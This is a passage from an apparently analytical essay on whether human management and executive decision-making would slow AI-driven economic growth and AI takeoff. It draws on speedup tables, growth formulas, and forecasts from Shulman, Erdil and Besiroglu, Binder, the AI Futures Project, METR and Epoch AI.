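| Share of time waiting on managers | Speedup from unlimited management alone | Where the evidence makes this plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | Factories where machines set the pace; large construction projects with a settled design |
| 30% | 1.4 | Badly managed factories; development programmes with long gaps between stages |
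| 60% | 2.5 | Engineering and office work that mostly sits in queues; choosing a new product or strategy |
| 90% | 10 | Single approvals and reviews, but no whole project |

The figures in the right-hand column are judgements, since nobody has measured this share for a representative set of projects. The firmest comes from the Indian mills, where output rose 9.4%, as it would if better management had removed waiting that took up about 9% of the time to fill an order. Adopting all 38 practices might have raised that share to 21%, but a well-run factory probably has less to gain.

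Work that passes between desks involves much more waiting. The speedups McManus reported for aerospace engineering jobs are equivalent to a waiting share of 50–75%, though an engineering job is only one part of building an aircraft. In the earlier example based on Eisenhardt's slow computer firms, deciding on a product took 54% of the time to launch, but some of that was necessary analysis.

Shares of 90% do occur in single steps. Pennsylvania now issues corporate licences up to 28 times as fast as before, and one company in Operation Warp Speed reviewed its trial data nearly nine times as fast as usual, but each of these steps was only part of a project.

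A long physical stage makes gains of this kind much smaller. Suppose a firm spends a year designing a product and three years building the factory, and that waiting on managers takes up 60% of the design time and 10% of the construction time. If managers were always available immediately, design would take about five months and construction 2.7 years. The whole project would take 3.1 years instead of four, a speedup of 1.3 times.

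If the economy still makes its goods with today's workers and machines, a speedup of 1.1 to 1.4 times from management alone seems reasonable for most physical projects, and perhaps two times or more for design and office work. A tenfold speedup does not seem reasonable. The main reason these figures could be far too low is that AI managers might find redesigns that remove the physical steps.

### If AI does the rest of the work too

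People who expect AI to transform the economy can accept all of this and still expect enormous speedups, because they expect AI to manage as well as do other work. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has influenced how many people in AI think about growth, argues this in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. Economists often object that even with brilliant AI scientists "you still need management". Shulman answers that managing is a job people learn, so anyone who assumes AI can learn every human job has already assumed that it can manage. An economist who leaves management to people is therefore no longer considering the case where AI can learn every human job.

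Take a project that spends 30% of its time waiting on managers, 50% on engineering and labour, and 20% on things that are hard to hurry, such as curing or safety follow-up:

| What AI does | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Management only, instantly | 1.4 |
| Engineering and labour only, ten times as fast | 1.8 |
| Both | 4.0 |
| Both, and a redesign halves the remaining waits | 6.7 |

Instant management makes the project 1.4 times as fast on its own, but 2.2 times as fast once AI has sped up the engineering and labour.

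Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, expects this to produce a sudden change. He thinks managers are a big bottleneck now because they have to work out how to use AI in their organisations, so adoption will lag well behind what the technology can do. But once AI is a better chief executive than any person, a firm can ask it how to use AI, and adoption could speed up enormously. Shulman agrees, and adds that firms will want to use AI in management early because managers are expensive.

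Shulman also answers Penrose's argument that firms can't quickly hire the experienced people they need to grow. He says chip companies such as TSMC expand more slowly than they could because new factories are risky investments and skilled engineers take time to recruit and train. AI could supply the skill, with people doing the physical work under its direction until there were enough robots. He also expects strong demand for chips to make new factories less risky. Turbine makers that remember the collapse in orders after 2000 might be harder to persuade that the risk of expanding has shrunk.

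In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow without assuming that management improves. Binder used US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He found that if robots did all the work using 2017 methods, physical output could double roughly every year, because the economy could put most of its output into building more machines and the robots to run them. Today there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. Because Binder's estimate only requires AI managers to be as good as American managers were in 2017, correcting the threefold gain in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate doesn't change it.

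### If people keep the decisions

Binder's forecast and others like it are more vulnerable if AI could do every job but people kept the final say. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) consider this among the objections to explosive growth in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, where they define such growth as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. If people don't trust AI to act on its own, they may keep the key decisions for themselves, and human decision-making could then hold everything else back.

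They treat those decisions as tasks that AI can't take over. Let f be the share of tasks that people keep, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI does all the other tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

f^(−1/(1 − σ))

With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. That is far above the ceilings in the earlier formula for adding management, partly because AI does 90% of the tasks here. The hundredfold rise also depends on all displaced workers moving into the remaining 10% of tasks, so that each of those tasks gets ten times as many people.

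For most jobs this is a fair assumption. Binder relies on it too when he says that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. It's much less convincing for executive decisions. A firm with 10,000 redundant clerks can't use them to make its chief executive decide faster, because they lack both the knowledge and the authority. If nobody can move into the remaining tasks, output rises only by a factor of

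f^(−σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks people keep | Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output if freed workers can do them | Rise in output if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100x | 10x |
| 10% | 0.3 | 27x | 2.7x |
| 25% | 0.5 | 16x | 4x |
| 25% | 0.33 | 8x | 2x |

Erdil and Besiroglu say something like the last row could plausibly block explosive growth, but they consider both its numbers unfavourable. They prefer elasticities between 0.45 and 0.87, from a review of studies of capital and labour, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At 30% growth a year, an eightfold rise takes about eight years and a doubling takes less than three. So if freed workers can't take on the remaining decisions, growth could be explosive briefly and then stop.

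This case assumes that the decisions people keep take up a tenth or a quarter of all tasks. Shulman thinks that share would shrink to almost nothing. Even if the law required a person to decide, he expects that person to approve whatever the AI advisers recommended, much as chief executives and politicians already sign documents their staff have written. Firms that insisted on real human decisions would lose business to those that didn't. The software company that He and colleagues studied ended up letting software approve some changes, which partly supports Shulman's view.

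Signing off quickly removes the delay by removing most of the oversight. Accepting that is a choice about safety and power as well as speed, so evidence on how firms work today can't settle it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that difficulties in getting AI to do what people want, regulation, and slow investment are each unlikely to block explosive growth, but they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even.

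### Waiting that no manager can remove

Shulman accepts one exception to his argument, which is that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If an essential step in making factories were growing a crystal for a set number of days, more workers and better managers wouldn't shorten it. He has looked for a step like this that would stop fast growth and hasn't found a good candidate. Engineers can often run experiments in parallel, simulate them or use a different material.

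Stubborn waits, such as the years of follow-up in some drug trials, do hold up individual projects. They do less to hold up growth, because a country can build many factories at the same time even if each one takes two years. A simple model shows how much the building time matters. Let a be the rate at which factories would multiply if construction were instant, L the time it takes to build one, and g the actual growth rate. Only factories that existed when construction began could contribute to it, so

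g = a × e^(−gL)

If factories would double every year with instant construction, they would double every two years with a two-year construction time and about every 2.7 years with a four-year one. Binder also finds that construction delays slow growth without stopping it. He estimates that the economy still doubles in well under two years with the delays included.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much faster projects would speed up economic growth. If 30% of a two-year construction time was spent waiting for managers, unlimited management would cut it to 1.4 years, a speedup of 1.43. The economy's doubling time would fall from two years to about 1.7, so growth would be only about 1.15 times as fast. A speedup measured on one project would therefore overstate the effect on growth, even if every project in the economy achieved it.

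Binder's forecast for the first few years is slower, because the economy would start with few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. He expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Mining and energy could also limit growth eventually, but Binder, Erdil and Besiroglu all think output could grow many times over before then.

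### Management in models of AI takeoff

In AI forecasting, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from automating part of AI research to greatly exceeding people at nearly everything. Most takeoff models have no separate term for management. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the main inputs to Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model are how well AI can substitute for human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how efficiently developers train AI. The model divides research into many tasks and tracks the share that AI can do. Deciding what to work on is presumably one of those tasks, but the model doesn't single it out.

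Automating the last tasks raises output the most. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula with σ at 0.5, reducing the share of tasks people do from 50% to 40% raises output by a factor of 1.6, while reducing it from 20% to 10% raises it by a factor of four. If steering research is one of the last things AI learns, a model that treats it as an average task will overestimate acceleration early on and underestimate it at the end.

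The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) comes closest to modelling executive judgement. It includes "research taste", which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The model combines taste with coding and with computing power for experiments. Once AI does all the coding, faster coding helps less and less because computing power is limited, so taste largely determines how fast takeoff goes.

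The forecasters ask whether improvements in taste alone could make AI progress explode, which depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. With one forecaster's median settings, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 20% longer, five doublings take nearly four years. If each later one takes 30% less time, the five take about 17 months.

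Part of this result comes from an estimate similar to the threefold gap between firms. It compares the value that top and median researchers get from each experiment, and in a 2026 update one member of the AI Futures Project raised the ratio from 3.7 to 4. Unlike the gap between firms, this ratio is meant to isolate judgement, so it doesn't need the correction for better machines. But it is still an estimate from a few forecasters, informed by a small amount of data.

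Researchers have begun to measure taste directly. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments. It expresses the benefit of better choices as a multiplier on computing power, since a laboratory that chooses better experiments can run fewer. Its forecasts assume that this multiplier doubles with every 4.6 points gained on Epoch AI's index of model capability. The AI Futures Project estimates that models now gain about 15 points a year, so the multiplier would double more than three times a year. If that continued, judgement in AI research would soon stop being scarce. But the test covers only some parts of taste, and a person who chooses experiments well may not be good at deciding which product a firm should make or when to abandon a rocket design.

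These models leave out much of what slows an ordinary organisation. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible and that governments don't intervene to slow them down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports that, under these assumptions, the project expects it to take 1.5 years to go from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work. One of the project's forecasters also sets a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. Waiting for an executive to approve the next training run would be one such step, if training runs still needed human approval.

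METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts rapid progress without assuming superhuman research judgement. The model uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032, and in most simulations research output rises by a factor of 300 to 3,000 by 2035. Forecasts like this must be reconciled with Google DeepMind's report in October that AI had not yet significantly accelerated its research overall.

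Economists expect AI that can run a business to take longer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave, on average, a 14% chance that the world in 2030 would be closest to a scenario in which AI can run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. The scenario combines several advances, so the figure isn't a forecast for AI management alone. The scenario doesn't describe a world with excellent AI managers and clumsy robots, where the evidence on management would matter most.

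### Estimating one technology at a time

A single speedup estimate for the whole economy hides most of these differences. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes defining one technology precisely, specifying what AI can do and how much of it is available, and then estimating how much time or what resources that AI would need to develop the technology.

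Forecasters have sometimes done the engineering analysis well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI, which cites this example, admits that it chose its examples to make the point and that a list of failed attempts would look less encouraging. It knows of only one public analysis that adds explicit assumptions about AI. In that analysis, Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plenty of robots and found that the system could double within weeks.

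The proposal would suit executive attention well, because a forecaster could change one assumption at a time. For example, Exyte estimates that a new chip factory takes 38 months to build in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. For the American factory, the forecaster would list the steps on the critical path and estimate the construction time with unlimited AI management and today's workers, then with AI engineers added, and then with robots added too. The Taiwanese time would be a useful check on the first estimate. If that estimate were well below 19 months, the forecaster would have to name the redesign that would let the American factory beat the fastest builders in the world.

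The forecaster should also run each case twice, once with AI free to make every decision and once with people approving the important ones. Executive attention would not be limiting that technology if the two finish dates were close. If the gap between them grew as AI took over the engineering and building, attention would be becoming the binding constraint.

Epoch AI answers the objection that nobody can model superintelligence by starting with AI that only matches top human experts. If a billion such experts could build something in three years, smarter AI could too. A forecaster can take the same approach to management, first assuming that every firm has managers as good as the best now working, about whom there is some evidence, and then treating any further gain from AI managers as separate and much less certain.
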